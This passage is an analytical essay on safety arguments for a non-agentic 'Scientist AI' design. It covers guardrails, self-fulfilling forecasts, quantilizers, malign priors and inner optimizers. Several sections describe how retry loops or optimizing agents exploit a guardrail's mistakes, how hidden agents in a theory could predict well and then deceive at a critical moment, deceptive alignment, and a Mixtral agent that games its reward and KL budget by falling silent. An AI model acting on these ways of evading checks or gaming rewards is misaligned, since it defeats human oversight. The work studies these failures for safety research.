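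Bengio and colleagues raise a related worry that when a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, a search for plans that satisfy both may find a loophole. In the table, the honest plans almost disappear as the goal gets harder.

### Testing the Guardrail

The main proposed defense is the guardrail, which the 2025 paper says must be at least as capable as the system it checks. Such a guardrail would probably stop a user who openly asks how to commit fraud. It is less reliable against a loop, because retrying until something passes is also a search for the guardrail's mistakes.

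Suppose a program draws 1,000 plans, ranks them by predicted profit and submits them from the top until the guardrail accepts one. The 100 most profitable plans are harmful, and the guardrail has an independent 1% chance of missing each one. The chance that it accepts a harmful plan is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Ending the search at the first refusal would reduce the risk to 1%. Both papers allow a safer response to a refusal than trying another plan, such as a fallback policy or a referral to a person, but neither requires one.

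Stopping early would not help if the guardrail were missing an entire theory of how harm occurs. Its errors would cluster among plans that cause harm in that way, and the first such plan would pass.

A guardrail also needs information about the whole loop. In the 2026 design, the information it receives about a query can optionally include a history of earlier queries. Without that history, fifty questions about solvents, suppliers and delivery times may each appear harmless. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total allowance of risk among the answers, or keeping a running account of it. They note that a real deployment would first have to establish how the risks of separate answers combine.

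Someone with full control of the software could remove the guardrail. The 2025 paper accepts that no technical measure is enough by itself and also calls for laws and international treaties.

### Testing audited selection

As a second answer, the 2026 paper requires the Scaffold to choose by explicit, audited criteria, including when it breaks ties and when it decides whether to release an answer. Acceptable criteria include accuracy on fixed data and a lower predicted probability of harm.

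This rule makes selection visible but does not limit its strength. Any auditor could understand the instruction "Draw 5,000 plans and carry out the one with the highest predicted profit", yet it describes a strong optimizer. Predicted profit is not among the paper's examples of acceptable criteria, but the examples are not a complete list, and the rule does not cap the number of candidates. Bengio and colleagues present the rule as sufficient for their analysis of the Predictor and leave the requirements for more capable scaffolds to future work. They also state that a scaffold may make the whole system agentic. A system like Meta-Harness would fail the audit because it has no explicit rule to inspect.

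Even choosing the candidate that looks safest can go wrong if there are enough candidates. Suppose 1,000 plans each carry a true risk of 5%, and the guardrail's estimates have random errors of about one percentage point. The lowest estimate will typically be around 1.8%, so the chosen plan will look nearly three times as safe as it is. With two candidates, the lower estimate would average about 4.4%. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* reports a version of this problem. Its speed measurements were noisy during the search because many programs ran at once, and several times careful retesting ranked the programs differently. The paper therefore warns against using the search scores to pick the winner. A Scaffold could likewise re-estimate the risk of its chosen plan with fresh samples, though that would correct only the random part of the error.

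### Forecasts that make themselves true

The Scaffold sometimes has to select among forecasts even when nobody is searching. If people act on a forecast, several different forecasts may each come true once published.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks how likely a startup is to succeed. Investors will read the answer too, so it affects how much money arrives and how hard everyone works. Heitzig supplies a formula for their reaction, which gives these values:

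| Published chance of success | Actual chance after publication |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 75% | 74% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 85% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 90% |

A forecast q is consistent if the chance of success after publishing q is also q. In the notation of the 2026 paper,

q = Q(Y given X and do(publish q))

where "do" marks publication as an intervention. Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point*. The startup has three of them, at 10%, 80% and 90%. The one at 80% is precarious, because slightly lower forecasts lead to still lower chances and slightly higher ones to higher chances.

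Some questions have no fixed point, meaning no forecast that stays accurate once it is published. If drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50%, the true chance might be 10% after such a forecast and 90% after any lower one. The Scaffold would then look for the forecast with the smallest error, which here is 50%, off by 40 points. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed in 1954 that a fixed point exists when people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast.

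Bengio and colleagues recognized in 2025 that a system that can choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts could in effect choose the future. One of their remedies was to ask the counterfactual question of what would happen if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that somebody will read it. The startup's chance is 40% without a forecast, so 40% is the correct counterfactual answer, but publishing that figure lowers the chance to 31%.

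The 2026 design removes the choice among fixed points from the Predictor. Each question to the Predictor specifies the published number, as in "if the system publishes 80%, how likely is success?", so it has one correct answer. The Scaffold collects these answers, finds the fixed points and picks one using its audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm.

If failure counted as a harm, that criterion would select 90%, and publishing that forecast would help the startup succeed. Few people would object. But if 30% and 70% were both self-fulfilling forecasts for the same candidate in an election, any rule for choosing between them would favour one side, and an audit would only reveal which rule had done so. The preference is now visible, which is an improvement, but the system as a whole still has it.

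### Answering with a set

Heitzig proposes publishing a set of probabilities instead of one number, chosen by a rule that leaves the oracle nothing to decide. It isn't enough to require that the set contain the event's probability after the set is published. Both {10%} and {90%} meet that requirement, so somebody would still have to choose between them. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 100% also meets it, but is useless because it rules nothing out.

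The stronger condition takes into account that readers may act on only part of the answer. Write f(C) for the chance of success after the oracle publishes the set C. The condition is

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

The set contains every chance that could result from readers adopting some part of it, and no others. The empty set is part of every set, and publishing it amounts to giving no answer, so 40% must be included. Publishing 40% leads to 31%, so that must be included too, followed by 23%, 17%, and so on towards 10%. A larger set allows more readings, which can add reactions but never remove them. The Knaster-Tarski theorem therefore guarantees that a smallest set satisfying the condition exists, and the oracle reports that set.

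The result is simpler if the answer must be an unbroken range. Heitzig proves that the range then runs from the no-answer baseline to the fixed point reached by asking repeatedly from that baseline. For the startup, this is 10% to 40%. The proof assumes that higher forecasts never lower the outcome and that a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than its individual values would. In Heitzig's simulation, any spread in the answer unsettles the founder and pulls the outcome towards the 40% baseline. When the range is narrow, this pull can move the outcome beyond the reactions to the individual values, which violates the second assumption. If the answer doesn't have to be an unbroken range, it includes every value from 10% to about 26% in the simulation, plus scattered points up to 40%.

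The designer can choose between two versions of the rule. The first uses the smallest set, which omits the optimistic fixed points at 80% and 90% because nobody starting from 40% would reach them. The second includes every fixed point and gives 10% to 90%. Heitzig regards this choice as a modelling decision, which the designer rather than the oracle makes in advance.

The baseline, which is the estimate of what happens when the oracle stays silent, is a more serious weak point. With the same reactions, a baseline of 79% would produce a range of 10% to 79%, while a baseline of 81% would produce 81% to 90%. A two-point error in the baseline could therefore reverse the message. The baseline is also hard to check, because only the published answer has an observed outcome. Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to unpublished answers as an open question.

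Heitzig presents the rule as a possible criterion for the Scaffold's tie-break, but notes that the Scaffold releases one number and the rule produces a set. Ranges may suit the Guardrail better. If the estimated probability of harm ran from 2% to 15%, a 10% limit would allow the action if the Guardrail used the midpoint, but not if it used the upper end. Heitzig suggests using the upper end to decide whether to go ahead, abstain or defer.

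## Is the prior over theories a safe starting distribution?

Keeping the best of n draws multiplies any option's probability by at most n, but this limit is reassuring only if the dangerous options were rare to begin with. The fourth disagreement is therefore about the sampler's starting distribution. A sampler of theories starts from the prior, which gives shorter theories higher probability whether or not they are safe to rely on.

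### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer for machines whose instructions leave out something people care about. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of a maximizer that is told to make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

A quantilizer needs a trusted *base distribution*, such as the distribution of choices that competent people would make. It ranks the options by estimated reward and keeps the top ones, whose base probabilities sum to q. It then draws one at random, in proportion to its base probability.

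Suppose a laboratory's experienced chemists design procedures, and one in 10,000 would start a fire. A quantilizer with q set at 1% draws from the fastest 1% of these procedures. In the worst case, all the dangerous procedures are in that group and make up 0.01% ÷ 1% = 1% of it, so the risk of fire is 1%.

To prove the general bound, write b for an option's base probability and c for its cost, which must not be negative. The quantilizer never gives an option a probability above b ÷ q. Adding up over all the options,

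expected cost ≤ sum of (b ÷ q) × c = (1 ÷ q) × expected cost under the base distribution

The proof does not use the ranking, so the bound holds however badly the machine estimates reward. For a given q, the bound depends only on the base distribution. If novices had designed the procedures and one in 20 of those procedures would start a fire, the same q would give a limit of 500%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%.

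A base distribution that favours short descriptions would be a poor one for choosing plans. If each extra bit halves a plan's probability, a plan that takes 20 bits to describe has a base probability of about one in a million. If that plan had the highest score, a quantilizer with q set at one in a million would choose it about 95% of the time. The quantilizer would then be close to an ordinary maximizer, because the base distribution makes a simple, high-scoring plan relatively likely.

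### From prior to posterior

The same proof works for any distribution that never exceeds a fixed multiple of its base. For a posterior, Bayes' rule gives the multiple for each theory:

posterior ÷ prior = likelihood of the theory ÷ average likelihood

The average likelihood across all theories, weighted by their priors, is 0.571 × 1 + 0.286 × 0.125 + 0.143 × 1, or 0.75, for the laboratory's compound. The never-ignites and large-batch theories have a likelihood of 1, so their probabilities rise by a factor of 1.33. The half-the-time theory's probability falls to a sixth of its prior. However much harm someone assigns to each theory, the expected harm under the posterior is at most a third higher than under the prior. After three small tests, the posterior therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer that keeps the top 75%.

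More data can make this factor grow exponentially. Suppose an instrument gives yes-or-no readings. One theory, with a prior of one in a million, predicts every reading correctly, and all the others give each reading a 50% chance of being yes. The last column is based on a 1-in-100,000 chance that a theory drawn from the prior would lead to harm.

| Readings | Posterior of the accurate theory | Largest ratio of posterior to prior | Limit on the chance of harm |
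|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,023 | 1% |
| 16 | 6.2% | 61,500 | 62% |
| 20 | 51% | 512,000 | None |
| 30 | 99.9% | 999,000 | None |

The factor nearly doubles with each reading until the accurate theory has much of the posterior probability. It can never exceed one divided by the theory's prior. That limit is a million here, but it is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for a theory 1,000 bits long. The guarantee provides no assurance after 17 readings, and the Scientist AI would learn from vastly more data.

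Tightening the limit would keep the system from learning much. The KL divergence of the posterior from the prior measures how much the system has learned from the data about which theory is true, and it cannot exceed the logarithm of the largest factor by which any theory's probability has risen. If every factor had to stay below 100, the system could learn at most 6.6 bits. That might be enough to choose among procedures that chemists already trust, but not to discover how the world works. Distance from the base distribution is a reasonable measure of how hard a system optimizes its plans, but when applied to theories it counts ordinary learning as optimization.

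### What a theory can cost

The bound also needs a number for how much damage each theory could do. A theory does damage only when somebody uses its predictions, so one candidate is the damage to expect if the laboratory acted on that theory alone. If the compound burns in large batches, acting on the never-ignites theory would be very damaging, because the staff would heat the batch. Acting on the large-batch theory would lose at most a production run, even if the theory is false. The more alarming theory therefore does less damage if it is wrong, and nobody can assign the numbers without knowing which theory is true.

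The proof also assumes that the system draws one option and incurs that option's loss. A guardrail instead averages over theories and compares the result with a limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and only the large-batch theory predicts a fire. If that theory's weight falls from 11% to 9%, the guardrail switches from blocking the action to allowing it. No theory's weight has risen by more than about 2%, but the risk of a fire has risen from zero to 9%, or more if the guardrail is wrong.

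More fundamentally, the prior is not a trusted base in Taylor's sense. People would be fairly comfortable carrying out a random procedure written by experienced chemists, but nobody would rely on a random theory from a simplicity prior, because it would probably be short and false. The Bayesian case for safety needs the data to move the system far from the prior and towards the truth. It requires the prior not to favor theories that fit the records and then fail at a critical moment.

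### Theories with agents inside

The sceptical online post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* traces the worry about such theories to a 2016 blog post by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano considered the *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior, which treats every possible computer program as a theory and applies the same length penalty as the Scientist AI's prior.

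Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* restates the argument with the example of predicting what a certain person will type. One program simulates our universe and reports what happens at that person's keyboard. The laws of physics may be short, but specifying which keyboard to read takes many bits. Another program simulates a simpler universe in which intelligent beings evolve, and reports what happens at one spot there. The universal prior ignores running time, so it does not penalize a program for simulating billions of years.

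The beings might discover that their physics is simple and infer that somebody elsewhere could be using a prior that gives their universe weight. They could then make the spot show accurate predictions of the person's typing. Each accurate prediction would raise the program's posterior weight. When a prediction was about to settle a decision they wanted to influence, they could make it false.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation that would suit them. People ask for a prediction of what somebody in a sealed room will write after a year of thought, and they want to use it before the year is over, so they cannot check it first.

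This matters only if the program with the beings is not much longer than the honest programs. Xu estimates that the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few simple rules, could be a universe that produces such beings. The rules, a starting pattern and a way of reading out one cell might take about 16 bytes, and Xu suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for such universes. Xu estimates that identifying one important decision made with this prior takes a million bytes or more.

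The beings could also concentrate on the cases they care about. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours them, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. If both guesses are right, the beings would have an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits over a program that spread its predictions evenly over every case. These figures are very rough. Xu describes the argument as closer to a claim that at least one such universe exists than to a claim about most of them.

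The sceptical post objects that no computer program can calculate the universal prior exactly, so beings inside a program cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They could study only practical approximations, which would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe, including its irrelevant galaxies, is extremely slow. A commenter replies that one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it will weigh their advice without building a copy of the government. The commenter concedes that a predictor that used its computing power perfectly should not have this problem, but adds that real predictors are rarely that efficient.

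The objection about speed is convincing for any system that LawZero could build soon. The 2025 paper predicts that its inference machine will underrate theories that take a lot of computation to apply, and a theory that simulates a universe takes about as much as any theory could. But the system is protected because it fails to match the exact posterior. The same paper argues that more computing power makes the answers more trustworthy because it brings them closer to that posterior. If the posterior were malign, the added power would eventually make them less trustworthy. Long before that, a system might be able to evaluate a smaller theory that contained a strategic forecaster instead of a universe.

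### Can ten bits keep an agent out?

The 2025 paper gives two reasons to expect theories with hidden goals to have little weight. Inserting an agent into a theory makes it longer, and ten extra bits cut its prior by a factor of 1,024. The agent is also likely to make the theory's predictions worse, partly because planning a takeover takes computation away from prediction.

The first reason is weak by itself because one bit of better fit offsets one bit of extra length. A theory that is ten bits longer but makes the data 1,024 times as probable has the same posterior as the shorter one. Over 1,000 records, the longer theory needs an advantage of only 0.01 bits per record, which means giving each record about 0.7% more probability. The table gives the odds of the longer theory against the honest one.

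| Fit of the longer theory, per record | Odds after 1,000 records | Odds after 2,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 bits worse | 1 to 1 million | 1 to 1 billion |
| The same | 1 to 1,024 | 1 to 1,024 |
| 0.01 bits better | 1 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |

With enough data, a theory's fit matters far more than ten bits of length. If agents do make predictions slightly worse, the evidence will eliminate their theories. The middle row is more troubling, because a theory that matches its honest rival until the critical moment keeps the same odds relative to that rival however much data arrives, just as small tests never separated the never-ignites theory from the large-batch theory. The length penalty then keeps its probability at about 0.1%, and whether that is safe depends on how the system uses its theories.

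Xu also answers the claim that a malign theory has to be longer. The program doesn't contain the plan to predict well and deceive later, because the beings inside it work that out for themselves. It could therefore be an entirely different and shorter program, rather than an honest theory with ten bits added. The 2025 paper's reply covers an agent inserted into a good causal theory, but not one that arises inside a program nobody would recognize as a theory of our world.

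The Scientist AI's theories are causal models, which may allow fewer such programs than the universal prior does. But the 2026 safety argument assumes that a correct model is among the candidates. To support this, Bengio and colleagues allow models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics and code, and give every model a prior above zero. A language that can express any scientific theory can also express a simulated universe with agents in it.

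The 2026 paper argues that under a broad prior, mechanisms that could support a difficult harmful plan should occupy only a small part of the space of models, because most mechanisms lack the necessary coordination. This is plausible, but accurate theories are also rare, since most programs predict nothing useful. Suppose the best honest theory takes 1,000 bits to describe and a malign one that fits equally well takes 990. Both priors are negligible, but the malign theory is 1,024 times as probable. The prior's safety depends on this relative probability, which neither paper estimates.

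Bengio and colleagues also reply that a posterior can include theories about malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. They add that if such a theory came to dominate, people could discover it by asking the system to explain the data, and the guardrail would become more cautious because the theory predicts the agent's harms. This is true of a saboteur in the laboratory, since a theory that somebody plans to start a fire raises the estimated risk of fire. But if the agents are beings in a simulated universe who want an action to go ahead, their theory would put the risk low and make the guardrail less cautious.

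Asking for explanations is more promising. Bayes' rule determines the theory's posterior probability, and the beings cannot change it by choosing what the theory predicts about fires. An accurate Predictor would therefore output the correct probability, but only if somebody asked about this theory or the Explainer generated it.

The formal argument does not settle whether the prior is safe. Bengio and colleagues list a neutral prior as one of the four ingredients of the safety case, and they exclude priors deliberately engineered to steer the system. Their bound on dangerous Predictors also measures harm by the posterior's own estimates, so a malign theory with a large weight would distort the measure of harm as well as the answers.

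### How much a malign theory can do with a small weight

Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with an estimated risk above 10%. A malign theory and an honest one both fit all the records so far, and the guardrail treats both as plausible. In the first two cases below, the true risk is 20%. The honest theory estimates it correctly, while the malign theory estimates zero. In the last case, the true risk is only 1%, but the malign theory estimates 100% to get the action blocked.

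| Method | Malign theory has 1% of the weight and hides a risk | Malign theory has 60% of the weight and hides a risk | Malign theory has 1% of the weight and invents a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-theory choice | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| One posterior sample | Allows 1% of the time | Allows 60% of the time | Blocks 1% of the time |
| Average over theories | 19.8%, blocks | 8%, allows | 2%, allows |
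| Worst plausible theory | 20%, blocks | 20%, blocks | 100%, blocks |

Best-theory choice ignores the malign theory until it becomes the most probable, and then follows it completely. Raising the posterior to a power has a similar effect. An exponent of 4 nearly eliminates a malign theory with 1% of the weight, but increases a 60% share to 84%.

If each decision relies on a single sampled theory, the malign theory has full control of that decision with probability equal to its weight. At a weight of 1%, it has a 99.3% chance of controlling at least one of 500 decisions, and one approval may be enough if the damage is permanent.

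Of the four rules, averaging gives a low-weight malign theory the least influence. Such a theory can change the outcome only when the honest estimate is already very close to the limit. The worst-case rule is the only one that still works when the malign theory has most of the weight, but it lets any plausible theory block a harmless action.

### Staying close to a Bayesian imitator

A theory with a small weight does little damage to an average, but an optimizer can seek it out. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning. Developers commonly fine-tune a language model to earn reward, with a KL penalty for diverging from the prior, a base model that imitates human text. The penalty is meant to stop the agent from doing things a person would not do.

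If the base were the person's actual behaviour, the penalty would be infinite for an agent that might do something the person never does. An imitator that has learned from limited data cannot rule actions out so completely. Suppose a careful chemist never mixes two particular solvents, but the imitator gives this a probability of 0.1%. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, and the imitator is a good model of the chemist, with a divergence of only 0.001 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). But the agent's divergence from the chemist is infinite, because the agent sometimes mixes the solvents. An agent can therefore stay close to a good imitator without its divergence from the person having any limit. If the agent faced this choice once, it could mix the solvents with certainty for a penalty of 6.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,000.

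The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator, a Bayesian that uses the universal prior. For any theory of how the chemist behaves, one can write a second theory that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts that the chemist will follow a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The second theory's program is longer only by the instructions for recognizing the event, calculating the reward and searching for the policy, plus a number that sets how close to the maximum the policy must come.

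If these additions take Δ bits, the twin starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original theory's weight. The two have made identical predictions so far, so the data cannot change this ratio. The imitator therefore always gives a share of at least 2^−Δ to the possibility that the chemist will start maximizing reward after the event. An agent that waits for the event and then follows this policy receives a total penalty of at most Δ bits, however long it continues.

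With an illustrative Δ of 30, a rule that allowed 0.1 bits of divergence per action would permit the switch once the allowance had accumulated over 300 actions. The theorem also shows a limit of the ten-bit reply. A ten-bit length penalty makes an agentic theory 1,024 times less likely, but an optimizer can undo that by incurring a ten-bit penalty.

More training data barely helps, because it can only increase the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, would make the problem worse, because the agent would then increase only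 the probabilities of reward-maximizing actions, even if the base were a perfect copy of the trusted person.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation, while the unmodified model wrote the student's side. The agent earned more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies more positive. It also incurred a penalty for diverging from the same unmodified model, and a hard limit kept the total divergence to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

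With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier rated as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5 each time. The agent used most of its 20 nats on its first few empty replies. After that, the base model assigned high probability to continued silence, so further empty replies used few nats. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success.

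A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make typical what the base model would do in only about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". The agent was therefore probably much further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the base model over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

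In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often and the 20-nat agent gave them more often, although the divergence per token was lower. Developers who look only at the average divergence per token could therefore miss a permanent change in behaviour.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily switch an imitator to a simple, inhuman pattern. It does not test whether reward-maximizing policies are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward maximization. Mixtral also does not perform explicit Bayesian inference, and a silent teacher is far less serious than a catastrophe.

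### Being pessimistic about the imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average over theories with a pessimistic imitator. The imitator uses the same kind of credible set as the oracle guardrail and assigns each action the lowest probability that any theory in the set assigns it.

Suppose that under one theory the chemist follows the standard procedure 98% of the time and mixes the solvents 2% of the time, and under another the chemist always follows the procedure. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability it has under either theory, which is 98% for following the procedure and zero for mixing the solvents. It uses the remaining 2% to ask a person for help. If the set of theories includes the correct one, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the chemist does, so the penalty is at least as strong as one based on the chemist's actual behaviour.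 An earlier theorem proves that the probability of asking for help eventually falls to zero.

With this method, the prior can contain malign theories without making the agent unsafe, as long as the correct theory also stays in the set. However, nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set, but where a catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to recommend this without a strong argument that the group covers every important theory. Ebtekar and Cohen's later agent uses another safeguard, handing control to a mentor when it expects a loss, but its guarantees also concern an idealized Bayesian.

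The theorem does not apply to the Predictor by itself, because the Scientist AI is not a reward-maximizing agent and the 2026 design predicts whether statements are true instead of imitating the people who make them. The theorem is more relevant to a guardrail that checks a strong agent's plans. An agent that searches for plans with a low estimated risk can exploit whatever the guardrail's theories have failed to rule out, much as the silent teacher exploited Mixtral's uncertainty. The remedy is also similar, since the lowest plausible probability of a trusted action corresponds to the highest plausible probability of harm. A guardrail that uses only the average is safest when no agent is searching for its mistakes, but the agents it is meant to check may be searching for them.

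## Can training a sampler give it goals of its own?

An agent that searches for a guardrail's mistakes could also develop inside the guardrail's own network. The fifth disagreement is about whether gradient descent, which lowers a network's loss by adjusting its parameters in small steps, can produce such an agent when the training objective contains no goal. The loss depends only on the network's answers, and two networks can compute the same answers in very different ways, one of which might involve a goal.

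### Inner optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective stored inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible networks. If it finds a network that runs a search of its own, that network is an *inner optimizer*, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer".

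The inner search may have a different objective from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. A program that looks for doors and one that looks for red things would do equally well in training. In a maze with blue doors, the second program would go to a red object instead.

A more dangerous case is *deceptive alignment*, in which the inner optimizer models the training objective and scores well on it only to achieve a different goal. During training, its answers could match those of an honest network.

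In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues judged that existing systems did not produce dangerous inner optimizers. They wrote mostly about reinforcement learning but thought other kinds of machine learning could also produce such optimizers.

### Why a sampler might learn to search

An amortized sampler meets several of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues expect to favour an inner search, including variety in the tasks. Their toy model measures optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining options. Training has a limited number of bits, which can go toward either tuning the network for each kind of task or building a search procedure that works for all of them.

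Suppose each bit of search power uses up 100 bits that could have tuned the system for particular kinds of task. With ten kinds, each loses ten bits of tuning and gains only one bit of search power. With 10,000 kinds, each loses a hundredth of a bit and still gains one, so building the search is worthwhile. Hubinger and colleagues say this model makes many questionable simplifications. Still, a system that has to answer any question people can put into words faces about as much variety as possible.

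A network that predicts people also has to predict their plans, and it could reuse the same machinery to make plans of its own. A preference for simple networks also favors planning, because the instructions for solving any maze can be shorter than a list of all the turns in one long maze.

Limits on computing time and memory make search harder. The Predictor has no memory between queries, and it produces direct answers in a single pass through the network. The Explainer relaxes these limits because its written statements can serve as memory while the system works on one question.

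Some search would be useful in a GFlowNet. The correct probability for each step depends on the total reward of all the finished theories that step could lead to, and a network that looked ahead could estimate this total better. Such a network might count as an inner optimizer, but it would be searching for probable theories. It would become dangerous if its objective extended to events outside the text it writes.

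LawZero describes the design as a generator that a neutral estimator holds accountable. The estimator can give a bad explanation a low probability, but it cannot score an explanation that the generator leaves out. A generator with a goal of its own could therefore do harm by omitting explanations, for example by never proposing that a large batch traps heat.

### Two senses of reward

GFlowNet training resembles reinforcement learning because a policy takes a series of steps and receives a score at the end. But "reward" can mean either a number that the machine computes from fixed data, such as prior times likelihood, or a number that depends on later events in the world, such as a company's profit.

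Gradient descent favors a process that steers events only when the reward depends on the world, as with the laboratory network rewarded for the fire. Bengio and colleagues point out that a network whose reward is computed from fixed data could not increase that reward even by influencing which data people collect next, because the current training run never uses those data.

A system can still develop goals when its reward is computed inside the machine. A robot in a simulation, for example, gets its reward from a calculation, but it learns to bring about outcomes in the simulated world and may pursue similar ones in the real world. Bengio and colleagues considered this problem in 2025, and one difference they list is that the Scientist AI answers questions of every type, while an agent in a simulation learns only to find actions that reach a goal.

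In principle, a sampler could develop an inner optimizer with its own goals even if its training reward does not depend on the world. This would require only an internal search that lowers the loss and an inner objective that happens to extend beyond the task. A world-dependent reward makes such an objective likely by reinforcing it. If the reward is instead computed from fixed data, the objective would have to arise by accident, which the 2026 safety argument tries to show is very improbable.

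### Loss bands and the safety bound

Training starts from random parameters and uses the data in a random order, so it has some probability of producing a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own Guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. They compare the whole deployment with a system that never answers and measure both risks by the exact posterior.

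They then sort all possible Predictors into *loss bands*, narrow ranges of training loss of equal width. *R_shell* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at initialization. *C_bad* is a limit on the factor by which training can raise the dangerous share, in any band and at any step.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the pieces fit together.

| Loss band | Dangerous at initialization, per billion | Dangerous after training, per billion | Factor | Chance that training ends in this band |
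|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10% |
| Medium | 4 | 40 | 10 | 30% |
| Low | 2 | 100 | 50 | 60% |

The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.6 × 100, or about 72 in a billion. R_shell is 4 in a billion. If no earlier step had a larger factor, C_bad is 50, and the theorem gives a limit of 50 × 4, or 200 in a billion. The limit exceeds the true figure because it combines the worst share with the worst factor, which come from different bands.

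The general proof follows the same steps:

chance of a dangerous Predictor = sum over bands of (chance of the band × dangerous share after training)

≤ sum over bands of (chance of the band × C_bad × dangerous share at initialization)

≤ C_bad × R_shell

The second line uses the definition of C_bad. The third replaces each initial share with the largest one and uses the fact that the bands' probabilities add up to one. The theorem also assumes that training never produces a kind of Predictor that had no chance of arising at initialization.

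Like the quantilizer's bound, this one multiplies a limit on a ratio by a base rate. C_bad replaces 1 ÷ q, and random networks replace the procedures that experienced chemists would write. The important difference is that a designer chooses q, while C_bad depends on how gradient descent behaves.

### Ten thousand coordinated errors

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because the harms they consider require many mistakes that fit together. Their example is a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where the harm is severe damage to the mental health of 100 initially healthy users through a long period of gradual influence. If each user's decline involves 100 critical replies, the Guardrail has to misjudge 10,000 replies as safe.

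If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given one of 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even if training multiplied that share by 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁴, the risk would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues warn that the 1% is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual share of Predictors with the whole harmful pattern, whether or not the mistakes are independent.

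The warning matters because the same parameters produce all of a network's answers. If one Predictor in a million had a fault that made it rate every reply as safe, R_shell would be at least one in a million, no matter how many replies the harm required. A compact inner goal could be a fault of this kind, because a process that pursued the harm and could identify which replies would advance it would generate all 10,000 mistakes from one mechanism, much as a short chess program can produce any number of games.

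Untrained networks may already have such a fault. A network whose outputs start near zero on the log-odds scale answers about 50% to every question. Bengio and colleagues suggest that this can make dangerous Predictors rarer at initialization, because a dangerous mistake requires a low estimate of harm. That is true if the guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a fixed threshold. But the 2026 Guardrail responds only to an *increase* in risk, so it blocks nothing if the Predictor always answers 50%.

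If the chatbot gives harmful advice, nearly every Predictor in the band where training begins would be dangerous, so R_shell would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. A second theorem in the paper's appendix avoids this problem by bounding each band separately and weighting it by the probability that training is in that band. Once training has left the first band, the dangerous Predictors there add little to the bound. The argument then depends on the low-loss bands, where a capable inner optimizer would also be.

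### What random networks reveal about trained ones

Random initialization almost never produces a network with low loss. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that randomly drawn parameters would make Pythia 31M, a small language model, behave nearly the same as its trained version. The chance was about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Many other networks would predict text equally well, so the chance of drawing any good network is higher, but still too low to find one this way.

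R_shell in the low bands is therefore a share of networks that researchers cannot sample directly. As the Pythia figure shows, training can make particular behaviour more likely by hundreds of millions of orders of magnitude, so the chatbot example's margin of 20,000 orders is not necessarily large. C_bad covers only part of this change, since it compares Predictors with about the same loss. If training chose among those Predictors according to how common they were at initialization, C_bad would be 1.

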